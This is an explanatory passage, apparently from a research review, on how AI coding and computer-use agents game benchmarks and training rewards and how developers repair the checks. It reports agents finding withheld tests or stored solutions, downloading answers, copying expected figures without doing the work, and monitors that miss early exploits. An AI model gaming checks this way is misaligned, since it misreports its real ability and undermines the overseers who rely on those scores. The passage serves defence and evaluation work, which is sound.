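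When Cursor, a company that makes a programming editor, blocked access to old code versions and the network, Claude Opus 4.8's score on a coding benchmark fell from 91.2% to 82.0%. Some of that drop may not be due to hacking, because programmers also use the network for legitimate purposes such as reading documentation. Cursor reports that its own model had the largest drop on another benchmark, which is a reason to take the comparison seriously even though it comes from a vendor.

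A repair can close one route to protected material and leave another open. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* describes a case in which developers removed a protected solution from the project's stored history. The recorded exploit then failed when repeated, so the repair seemed to work. But when agents attempted the task afresh, in one of seven runs an agent found a copy of a withheld test elsewhere on the machine. After the developers removed that copy too, no agent reached the protected material, and in one run an agent solved the task honestly.

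Rerunning agents on a repaired task also shows whether the task is still possible. In another case, three agents had downloaded a robot description that they were supposed to reconstruct. Each agent then tried three more times with the network blocked, and only one of the nine attempts passed. The study tested its repairs on just three tasks, none of them described as graphical. Many computer-use tasks need a live website, so developers could not block every connection.

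The same study also cites a DeepSeek report that its agents looked for answers through unintended routes during reinforcement learning, and that the company responded with limits on files and network connections.

### Recomputing results and attacking the check

A checker can also depend too heavily on its answer file. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to turn a messy dataset into a spreadsheet, a report and a set of slides. Most of the reward came from matching expected files, and the same figures earned points in all three documents. An agent could therefore score well by reproducing the expected values without cleaning the data.

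As a remedy, Shi and colleagues say they recalculate the results from what the agent submitted, count each figure once, score formatting separately and use the reference only as a secondary check. They don't report an experiment comparing agents before and after the change. For the taxi claim, this remedy would mean comparing the amount in the portal with the receipt instead of comparing taxi.pdf with a stored example.

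However, recomputing the result would not expose the agent that copied the risk reports, because correct figures are still correct when copied. Fresh data for each run would make a memorised answer useless. *Multi-step SWE* generates new inputs when it grades optimisation tasks and uses different inputs to test correctness and speed, so a program can't reuse outputs it stored during the first test in the second. *AndroidWorld*'s randomly filled templates could offer similar protection.

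*Multi-step SWE* also describes testing its checks with submissions designed to earn the reward without doing the work. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* describes an automated version from another project, in which one model searches for exploits, a second repairs the check and a third confirms that legitimate solutions still pass. On one coding benchmark, this reduced the attack success rate from 62% to zero. The result does test the defence, but only against attacks the first model could find.

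### A second checker that never gives rewards

If an agent learns to satisfy one judge, a separate checker can reveal that its work has stopped improving. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this by training models to write answers to medical and science questions. Each model was trained against either a weak judge or a strong one, and a separate reference panel scored their answers. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 76 to 82% of verdicts, and the strong one on 92%.

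With the weak judge, the training reward diverged from the panel's verdicts, and the model performed best at step 200. With the strong judge, the reward stayed close to the verdicts, and the model was still improving at the last checkpoint. Even then, the whole panel rejected 15 to 28% of the items for which the model had newly earned credit, but this share did not grow during training.

Wan and colleagues applied the same idea to a graphical interface by comparing CUAJudge with *OSWorld*'s rules. In both studies, the second checker detected the problem but didn't prevent it. A developer could use such a checker to decide when to stop training or replace the judge. Once its verdicts become part of the reward, though, the agent can learn to exploit it too, and the developer needs another independent checker.

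### Reading the runs that scored well

A reviewer looking for exploits should begin with successful runs, because training reinforces those most strongly. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on coding agents, proposes an automatic monitor that examines how an agent obtained its information during reinforcement learning and corrects the reward if a success looks suspicious. It argues that cleaning up the starting state can't remove every shortcut, because some depend on how the agent chooses to search.

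The monitor has to read the whole run. In Roth and colleagues' tests with the general warning, half of the first accesses to the planted files happened in the first quarter of the run. On a desktop, a judge that received only the last five screenshots would miss most such accesses, even if an earlier screenshot clearly showed the answer file.

Correcting individual rewards by hand could require a very large number of reviews, as the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues suggest, but a few clear examples may be enough to repair the check. Once Froger and colleagues had recognised the pattern of meaningless code, they could add a style check that applied to every later run.
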